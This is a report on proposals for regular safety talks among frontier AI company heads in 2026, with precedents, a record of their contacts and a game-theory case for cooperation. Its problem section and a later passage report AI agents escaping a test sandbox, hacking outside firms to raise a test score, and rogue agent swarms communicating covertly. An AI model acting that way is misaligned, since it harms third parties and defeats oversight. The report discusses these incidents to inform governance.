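# Regular safety talks among the heads of frontier AI companies, and precedents from nuclear and other dual-use diplomacy

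## What is being proposed

Regular safety talks among the heads of frontier AI companies are a proposed way for business rivals to address dangers that none of them can handle alone. A *frontier AI company* is one that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The few such companies compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, and several of their heads say publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe. Supporters of the talks want the heads to discuss safety on a schedule, instead of whenever a summit or crisis brings them together.

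Five American or American-owned companies come up most often. In September 2026 Sam Altman was chief executive of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Elon Musk ran SpaceX, including its AI business, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). It is less clear who heads Google DeepMind, Google's AI arm. Demis Hassabis co-founded it and led it until August 2026, when he gave up the chief executive's title to become DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive.

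### The problem

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) had escaped from a locked testing environment. They reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. They did this to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that more capable agents that behaved just as badly could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

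Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its test, and half of the problem is that one company's risk-taking can harm others. The other half is competition. If a company spends an extra three months testing a model, its rivals may use that time to take its customers. Axios compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, because everyone may be safer if all companies slow down together, but a company that slows down alone loses.

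In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any single company from slowing down by itself.

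*Pacing*, the word in that title, means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, and can include a temporary pause. The term covers very different amounts of restraint. Amodei writes that pacing means taking adequate time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are, not halting training. Altman has said that progress will stay rapid but should be slower than it otherwise could be. Yet the most demanding item on Amodei's list of what governments might sign is a "full pacing, or even 'pause'", according to Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. On 12 September 2026, Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) cautions in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that they might not agree on what "slow" means.

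### Four forms of contact

The day before those endorsements, Alyson Shontell, the editor-in-chief of *Fortune*, asked Altman why he did not get in a room with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis and come up with a plan. "I think that will happen," Altman replied. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026), the resulting article, opens by reporting that the companies may be close to a pact to slow AI development. Much of the public debate similarly conflates a meeting with a pact to slow down. At least four arrangements are under discussion.

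The most modest proposal is an **emergency contact line**. Each company names someone who will answer at any hour, and the companies agree in advance on how callers will prove their identity. In an incident like the July break-in, agents loose on the open internet might next enter a competitor's systems, or the competitor might be about to run a similar test in an environment with a similar security hole. A call in the first hour would let the competitor's engineers check for both. Any of the companies might need to make such a call, since Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The line would cost almost nothing and reveal few secrets, but it would help only after something had gone wrong.

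**Regular meetings** happen whether or not anything has gone wrong. A fixed schedule matters because without one, somebody has to ask for a meeting, and competitors will see that as a sign of worry. The heads do meet occasionally. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all attended a working lunch with President Trump and other leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), but that was a single event arranged by governments. The safety talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closer to the proposal. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said in mid-September that they had been under way for several weeks, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). A standing version might bring the heads themselves together every month or quarter to review recent near-misses and failed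 safeguards.

Both of these are *channels*. A channel is a standing way for rivals to exchange messages or meet, and it binds nobody to act.

A **shared body with staff** employs people to do the work between meetings. One has existed since 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on safety. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned a more ambitious one, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for testing models before release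 and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors, but nobody had said what it could do to a company that ignored it.

李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the authority's planners were also still debating whether it should run its own safety tests or leave them to the US Commerce Department's testing centre. The article also cites criticism from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve anything. Permanent staff can keep records and continue working during a quarrel between two chief executives, but they have only the powers that the member companies choose to give them.

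The last proposal is an **agreement to limit conduct**, meaning a mutual promise to do something or refrain from it. One leading developer, quoted in Lawfare, says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner". An agreement need not go that far. Amodei has outlined a range of possible deals between governments, and companies could make similar ones. The easiest is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The others, in increasing order of difficulty, are testing before release, a speed limit on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves, and a limit on the overall rate of progress.

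An agreement is the only one of the four arrangements that limits anyone's conduct by its own terms, so it raises the question of how anyone would know if a company cheated. *Verification* means using independent evidence to check that a party has kept its promise. The mechanism most discussed in 2026 is the *embedded evaluator*, an outside safety tester with lasting, employee-like access inside an AI company. Huamani and Chan describe teams with offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

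The four proposals are worth considering separately because arguments about one often fail when applied to another. The complaint that rivals are forming a cartel is a serious objection to a joint limit on new models but a very weak one to an emergency number. Evidence that hotlines calmed nuclear crises would not show that companies would keep a promise to pause. A person can consistently support the telephone line and the monthly meeting but oppose the pact.

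### Why the heads themselves

Safety researchers at rival companies can already learn a lot from each other, such as how to test whether a model deceives its users or how to monitor what agents do. But they cannot delay a release, stop a training run or commit the company's money. In this report, a *company head* is the person who can do these things, usually the chief executive.

Employees' actions in the summer of 2026 show how limited their influence is. Even senior, well-informed people had only petitions, publicity and resignation to work with. More than a thousand employees signed a statement addressed to the government. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied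 publicly that he estimated the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10%. Oreskovic reports both Coxon's and Hubinger's remarks.

Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause model training. He also ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do. Amodei announced the embedded evaluators in an essay, and within days a competitor had promised to do the same. These decisions didn't require a treaty, but they did require someone who could commit the whole company. When two such people meet, one can make an offer that depends on the other's answer.

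It follows that it matters who attends. Shontell's question to Altman named Hassabis for Google DeepMind, but Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai, has overseen the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models, since August. Hassabis has great standing, but a promise to hold back a Gemini model would presumably need Pichai's consent. Alexandr Wang, not Zuckerberg, represented Meta at the G7 lunch. Even a chief executive has to satisfy investors. According to Nolan, Jeff Dean, who left his post as Google's chief scientist in August to start a company, said that working outside a public company gave his team room to make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

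Talks between chief executives also carry a legal risk. *Antitrust law*, called competition law outside the United States, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrict competition. A joint decision by two chief executives to hold back their products might alarm a regulator, however good their motives, while two researchers comparing test methods probably would not. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

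### Terms from older rivalries

People on every side of this debate compare AI to nuclear weapons. Amodei compares a speed limit on AI to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent. These comparisons start from the fact that AI is a *dual-use technology*, one that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Nuclear fission, which powers cities and bombs, is the classic case, and gene synthesis is a newer one.

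Two other terms come from the same history. A *confidence-building measure* is a step that lowers fear of surprise without limiting anyone's weapons, such as giving notice of a missile test. An AI company might do something similar by telling its rivals before it starts an unusually large training run. *Unofficial diplomacy*, which diplomats often call Track Two, consists of talks between private people from rival countries who have access to their governments but no authority to bind them. The heads of AI companies are also private citizens, but they have direct authority over what they would be discussing. Altman can stop a training run at OpenAI, whereas a physicist at an unofficial Cold War meeting had no power to dismantle warheads.

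### Three views

Some people want the companies to start **direct talks** now, on their own. Altman took this position in September, when he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official who has promoted the argument that a slowdown would help China catch up, also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves voluntarily. If they did not, Sacks wrote, their appeals would look like "another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape public rules for private advantage.

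Others want **talks under public authority**, in which a government convenes the companies, sets the terms or at least gives legal cover. Amodei is in this group, since he expects the most useful coordination to need government support. Altman's company, OpenAI, partly shares this view. It wrote in a blueprint for federal rules that no one lab or company should decide the pace of AI, and that the choice belongs to democratic processes. By July 2026 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulating the frontier, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found the three plans remarkably similar. The planned standards authority is private partly because, Stan reports, the companies first wanted federal oversight and turned to a body of their own after a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

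The third view is **opposition to private talks**. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a handful of powerful labs in one country would be setting limits for everybody "behind an antitrust waiver". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They still propose a structure for safety talks until Washington takes the lead, so they object to talks on the companies' own terms rather than to all talks.

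## The record of contact among AI company heads

The heads of the leading AI companies have attended the same meetings many times since 2015. Someone else nearly always invited them (a charity, a government, once a king), and they addressed much of what they said to the host. As far as public reports show, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had never met on their own to discuss safety by early December 2026. Their staff have had more regular contact.

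### From Puerto Rico to Seoul

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a young charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gathered several dozen researchers and entrepreneurs in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Musk, Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever attended. Sutskever helped Altman and Musk found OpenAI at the end of that year. The meeting produced an open letter calling for research into safe and beneficial AI, and Musk gave $10 million to fund some of that research.

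The institute held a second meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, in California, where Musk and Hassabis sat on the same panel about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The participants drew up 23 principles. The fifth, "Race Avoidance", was that teams building AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The company heads were asking for more or less the same thing again in September 2026. But in 2017 nobody was responsible for bringing the teams together or defined what counted as cutting corners.

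By 2023 a government was hosting the meetings. In May, President Biden and Vice President Harris summoned the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to remind them of their responsibilities, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies asked for a follow-up meeting on cybersecurity threats, and the White House held it.

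Seven companies then signed voluntary commitments in July. They agreed to red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside a company attack a model to find out what harm it could do. They also agreed to share information between organisations about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*. In the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful than the best of the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such regulation, so on that wording the commitments still stand.

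Within a week of signing the White House commitments, four of the seven companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum. *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate*, a look back at the commitments a year later, describes it as a nonprofit for discussion and action on AI safety and responsibility. The founders gave it an executive director and a board drawn from the member companies, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Musk's company was not among the founders. The forum's work mostly involves specialists, who compare ways of testing models and, under an agreement announced in 2025, can warn each other about vulnerabilities and threats. It is a standing channel between the companies, but membership does not require their chief executives to speak to each other.

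Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk all attended the first international AI safety summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, this time including Musk's xAI, signed a more demanding promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If no safeguard could do this, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

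This is formally a promise to stop, which none of the pledges of autumn 2026 contains, but each company set its own thresholds and judges whether it has reached them. A company approaching its threshold does not have to warn its rivals. In a joint statement published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, the governments and other participants who met in Paris only "note[d]" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits.

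### The summer of 2026

The G7 lunch on 17 June in Évian-les-Bains, France, was closed to the press. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis attended with about a dozen other technology executives, including the heads of Mistral, Cohere and Salesforce, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

Amodei told the assembled leaders that their countries should cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, and exclude China. Altman called for an international forum that would set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks. Both accounts are thinly sourced. Amodei's remarks come from a single unnamed source who spoke to CNBC, and Altman's from a briefing that OpenAI gave reporters. Still, they suggest that the three heads wanted similar things from governments. It is not known whether they discussed their own companies' conduct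 with each other.

More substantial contact began later in the summer. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were already discussing an industry standards body before Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said on 15 September that they had been in contact for "several weeks", which suggests a start in August, or perhaps late July. That would be soon after the Hugging Face break-in became public. Lehane also said the three did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, Deccan Chronicle reported.

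These were probably talks among staff. Lehane spoke of OpenAI's "engagement" with its competitors, not of meetings between Altman and Amodei, and a chief executive would normally delegate decisions about how to test models and certify auditors. The heads must have known about the talks, though. According to Oreskovic, Altman told *Fortune* on 11 September that there were "private discussions" and that the participants should at some point announce them as a group. He may have meant the standards body or something more ambitious. The same week, Bloomberg News reported that Altman had told OpenAI's employees the company might coordinate a pause with other labs, but that it was unclear whether all of them would agree.

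The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI came out of discussions among the same three companies. Of all the contacts in 2026, these discussions seem to be the strongest example of contact that the rivals sustained themselves. They do not include Meta or SpaceXAI, and no timetable of meetings is public.

### Nine hours on 12 September

The best-known exchange between the company heads took place in public, on a Saturday. Berkowitz gives the times, all of them Eastern:

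- At 10 a.m. Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing for a slower pace of development.
- About an hour later Musk quoted it on X and wrote, "Dario is right." Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.
- At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."
- At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and that the details needed working through.

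These were online posts by four people, not a negotiation. None of them asked another a question, and Musk committed himself to nothing by agreeing that Amodei was right. Neither Pichai, whose consent Google would need, nor Zuckerberg took part.

One part of the exchange did resemble an offer and a reply. Huamani and Chan reported that Altman called Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators a "great idea" and matched it. So a rival can match a specific promise in public, without a meeting or a lawyer. But this works only for steps a company is willing to take alone, and Amodei's promise did not depend on Altman's reply. A conditional offer, such as "we will delay our next model if you delay yours", needs somebody to settle how long the delay is, which models count and when it starts.

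Altman was also probably not just following Amodei's lead. In an interview with *Fortune* the day before the essay appeared, he was already saying that OpenAI could not push capabilities much further without progress on monitoring and alignment. Berkowitz offers a less flattering explanation for the sudden agreement. Members of Congress were pressing for action 51 days before the midterm elections, and showing restraint publicly may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Both explanations could be true. No joint agreement to slow development had followed by early December.

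### The White House accord

What followed instead, 17 days later, was a pledge about each company's internal arrangements. On 29 September President Trump met the leaders of the big AI companies at the White House. They signed a document called the **Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities**, which Trump published the same day as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of all kinds.)

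This was the fullest gathering of company heads in the record. Pichai signed for Alphabet, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed for that company instead of Altman, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

Each company promised four things:

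1. to put controls in place that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into computer systems
2. to give an internal team the power to make sure those controls work
3. to bring in outside auditors and evaluators
4. to have an independent committee of its board review the resulting reports

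All four concern what a company does internally. The document has no clause on pacing, although four of the most prominent people in the industry had endorsed pacing that same month. It also has no clause under which a company would warn a competitor or meet with one again. Its premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to the opposite of the argument that no company can slow down alone.

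Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Huang said that the developers were "moving together as one". Amodei was more reserved, and said that the ways of addressing AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. Zuckerberg called it a start, "an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). He is probably right, because an accord that six companies with different views of the danger all have to sign will be limited to what the least worried of them can accept.

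The accord did gain some administrative structure. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The commission enforces antitrust law, so its chairman might otherwise investigate a gathering of these companies rather than help to run one. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). It also told the companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

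On 3 December the task force's chairs and "AI company leaders" agreed on dates for the accord's four goals. The phrase, from Semafor as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), may or may not mean chief executives. The internal teams and the arrangements with outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026. The controls and the board committees are due by 31 January 2027, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. LaCasse calls these deadlines binding but says the consequences of missing one are unknown, and Semafor describes the accord itself as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the same six companies as in September, so none had dropped out by then.

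The task force is the closest thing to a standing arrangement above staff level, but it connects the companies to the government, not to each other. If OpenAI reported an incident, the report would go to Washington, and Anthropic and Google might not hear of it in time to check their own systems.

### Scotland, Paris and a joint statement

On 17 September King Charles hosted AI leaders, including Huang, at Dumfries House, a country home in Scotland. Confidential discussions continued for more than two months with help from the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that arranges private conferences on international affairs. They produced the ten **Dumfries House Principles**, which the foundation published on 4 December at a reception in Buckingham Palace.

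Under the principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", frontier development should be prudent, and humans should remain in control. Their aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), and LaCasse found it unclear whether they bind anyone. Hassabis came to the palace, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The foundation's announcement quotes George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) mentions only "representatives" of the companies.

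The text is vague enough that a company could sign it and change nothing. The process behind it is more relevant to regular talks. People from rival companies continued confidential discussions between two fixed gatherings, and the king said the discussions had involved "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement".

Six countries and ten companies signed the **Paris Call for AI Safety and Security** of 9 November. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting, which about 50 people joined by video, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The companies promised mechanisms for shutting models down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement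 power.

The promise to share alerts comes closer than any other pledge of that autumn to the emergency contact line. OpenAI signed it, as did Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked in July. But Google and Meta stayed out, and SpaceXAI is not listed as a signer. The alert system would therefore miss three of the five companies whose agents are most likely to cause or encounter the next such incident.

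On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses that their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards. Agreeing on the wording took at least some direct contact between the two competitors, but how far Altman and Amodei were personally involved is not public.

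### Who has actually talked to whom

The contacts of 2026 look less impressive when sorted by who took part and whether they were due to happen again.

| Contact | Who took part for the companies | Regular? |
|---|---|---|
| G7 lunch, 17 June | Heads, with about a dozen other executives and national leaders | No |
| Standards-body talks, from about August | Probably staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Sustained, but on no known schedule |
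| Posts of 12 September | Four prominent leaders, in public | No |
| King Charles's gatherings, 17 September and 4 December | A few leaders, otherwise representatives | Two events, with confidential talks between them |
| White House accord, 29 September | Five heads, and Brockman for OpenAI | No, but it led to the task force |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Altman and Amodei by video, among about 50 people | No |
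| Task force deadlines, 3 December | "AI company leaders", not further identified | Standing body, run by the government |
| Cryptography statement, 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI as companies | No |

The company heads meet when a president or king invites them, and afterwards it is mostly their employees who keep talking. No row in the table shows company heads meeting on a schedule, as the proposal asks.

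Personal dislike may be part of the reason. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues. Musk co-founded OpenAI, fell out with Altman and sued both Altman and the company in 2024. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, writes that Amodei "deeply distrusts" Altman, and that Altman's habit of telling different people different things has left Amodei, Musk and many former colleagues "loathing him". This account is a second-hand summary of a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, and it reflects the views of people who have quarrelled with Altman. Still, such distrust matters for talks, because people are unlikely to rely on a private assurance if they suspect the speaker has given someone else a different one.

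The hostility has not kept them apart entirely. Musk and Brockman signed the same accord while on opposite sides of that feud, and Altman endorsed Amodei's essay within three hours. He told *Fortune* that the industry "cannot let egos or incentives for profit or anything else get in the way". But the hostility might help explain why so many of the invitations have had to come from outsiders. James Arroyo, the Ditchley Foundation's director, said that the gathering of AI leaders would not have been possible without the king's "unique convening power". Arroyo has an obvious reason to flatter the king, but nobody had to lose face by accepting the invitation.

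## The case for direct and regular talks

In April 2026, five months before the company heads endorsed a slower pace, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* what made it so hard for them to coordinate. Four of the people supposedly trapped in a race to build dangerous AI were Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who were themselves warning of a huge risk to humanity. Grace questioned the common view that nobody can stop such a race, asking whether a pause would really fail to happen if those four talked and decided that they all wanted one.

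Grace's short post consists mostly of questions. She asks why the four could not win over the other people whose consent they need, or work out how to verify and enforce a pause. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them, Hassabis, has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Grace concluded that they were not bringing "their A game". Her questions put the burden on anyone who calls coordination impossible to say what prevents it.

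The case for direct talks is persuasive because so few people are involved. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI company to pause training for six months, and tens of thousands of people signed it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that no company paused because none could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei can tell Altman directly what he will do, which Altman cannot learn from a public letter.

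The word "easy" now seems less accurate, since the four men's agreement in September did not lead to a joint slowdown. But they have not met on their own to try to arrange one, so nobody knows how hard it would be. The talks would now probably need to include Pichai and Zuckerberg too, but a group of six could still meet around one table.

### Starting before there is a law

Altman said in September that OpenAI does not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, which is the clearest statement that companies can start on their own. His post, quoted in *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), was about safety work and shared standards, not meetings between chief executives, so it supports the talks only indirectly.

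A company can do only some safety work alone. Altman said that older safety policies concentrated on releasing finished models and neglected what happens during development. OpenAI therefore now writes a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that something is safe enough to go ahead, before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. OpenAI can do this by itself, but it cannot know whether Anthropic's or Google's safety cases are as strict as its own unless somebody at those companies tells it. Altman also wants shared industry standards for monitoring and for misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend), which companies would have to agree on together.

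The companies and the government may also end up waiting for each other. 李 reports that the draft White House order, which would have created a regulator run jointly with industry, stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would get further involved. The government did act soon afterwards, but its accord does not specify what the companies should tell each other.

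### How trust can change the outcome

The best theoretical argument for talks comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), in which three OpenAI researchers analysed when competing AI companies would spend enough on safety. In their model, a company cooperates if it keeps its safety spending at an acceptable level, however hard it competes on everything else. Whether cooperation is worthwhile depends on what the company expects its rival to do.

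Suppose two companies can each be careful or race. The table uses invented numbers to show what one of them gets, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about. The other company faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 10 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 7 | 4 |

Let *p* be the chance, in the company's estimation, that its rival will be careful. Being careful is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Care pays when

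10*p* > 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* > 4/7, or about 57%.

If each company thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will be careful, both will race and both will get 4. Both would prefer 10, the highest payoff in the table, but they race because they are afraid of getting 0. Suppose the two heads then talk, and each comes away thinking the chance is 60%. The payoffs in the table are the same, but being careful is now worth 6 on average and racing 5.8, so both companies are careful and both get 10.

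But suppose that a company racing against a careful rival gets 12 instead of 7. Racing is then the better choice at every value of *p*. Even a company that is certain its rival will be careful gets 12 by racing and only 10 by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and talk alone achieves nothing if it is played only once.

So a lot depends on whether the real number is closer to 7 or to 12. The heads' own warnings suggest it is closer to 7. Oreskovic reports that Altman told *Fortune* a 10% risk of catastrophe was not acceptable, and someone who believes that should see little value in winning a reckless race. Being careful may also cost companies this successful relatively little. Berkowitz suggests that they may be choosing between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches".

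On the other hand, a lead of a few months could be worth a great deal if it lets a company stay ahead permanently. Askell and colleagues note that the temptation to race grows when the leaders are close together. They also acknowledge that being first may not be such an advantage, since latecomers can learn from the pioneer's mistakes. The number probably also differs between companies. If even one company's number is 12, it will race whatever anyone tells it, and a rival that knows this will race too, because 4 is better than 0.

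Trust is one of five factors that make cooperation more likely in the 2019 paper. The other four are the payoffs in the table, and talks can change what the heads believe about those too. Suppose that after hearing a frank account of a rival's near-miss, both heads decide that a race between them would be worth only 1 to each, instead of 4. Care is then the better choice whenever *p* exceeds 1/4. The heads would need much less trust because they would have more to fear from a race.

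### When a cheap promise is believable

An obvious objection to such talks is that a chief executive gives up nothing by promising to be careful and can order the opposite the next morning.

A promise that the speaker gives up nothing to make is fully believable if it passes two tests. The speaker must want to keep it if the listener believes it, and a speaker who planned to break it must have nothing to gain from being believed. In the example where a lone racer gets 7, a promise to be careful passes the first test, because if the rival believes it and is careful too, keeping the promise brings 10 and breaking it brings 7. But it fails the second test. A company that has already decided to race gets 7 if its rival is careful and only 4 if its rival races, so it would make the same promise as an honest company. When a lone racer gets 12, the promise fails both tests.

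A listener should therefore give the promise some weight, but not full weight. With a payoff of 7, the only reason to race is fear that the other side will, and two heads who talk frankly might relieve each other of that fear. They could reassure each other further by accepting a small burden. Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators is an example, because a company that planned to cut corners on safety would not want outsiders to have access to its offices.

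A warning about an incident is much easier to believe than a promise. If OpenAI tells Anthropic that a common type of testing environment has a flaw, Anthropic's engineers can check for themselves. OpenAI could waste a day of their time with a false alarm, but they would then ignore its next warning. Talks should therefore start with facts the listener can check and leave promises to give up an advantage until later.

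### What regular talks could deliver

**Warning of incidents** is the most immediate benefit. The Hugging Face break-in was one of several incidents in 2026. Oreskovic describes swarms of rogue agents that secretly communicated on message boards and disused wiki pages. A company that has found its own agents doing this knows what such messages look like. If it told its rivals, they could search for similar messages that day. A warning can also slow the race a little. If rivals learned at once of a pause like the one OpenAI made after the break-in, they would have less reason to hurry.

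The talks would also provide a **tested contact for emergencies**, since an emergency number that nobody ever calls may turn out to be useless. A contact list drawn up in July 2026 would have named Hassabis for Google DeepMind, but by September other people would have had the authority to stop a training run there. If the companies speak every month, they will notice such a change.

**Common danger thresholds** would take more work. Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, each company decides for itself what level of risk is intolerable. Two companies could therefore get the same alarming result from the same test on similar models, and one would stop while the other released its model. Staff can draft a common threshold. The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would decide which models need evaluation and specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary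 promises, according to 李. But a threshold that could delay a company's most important product needs the approval of the company's head.

The heads could also give each other **notice before risky steps**. OpenAI already writes a safety case before a major training run, so it could tell its rivals that a run was about to start and that it had written the case, without describing the model. Without such notice, rivals may hear a rumour and assume the worst. Askell and colleagues warn that companies can overestimate how much their interests conflict, and that hostile language about rivals can become self-fulfilling.

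Notice would also help OpenAI keep a promise it made in 2018. The company said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most kinds of work) before it did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to know how close the project was and how careful it was being, and it could hardly learn either without talking to the people in charge of the project.

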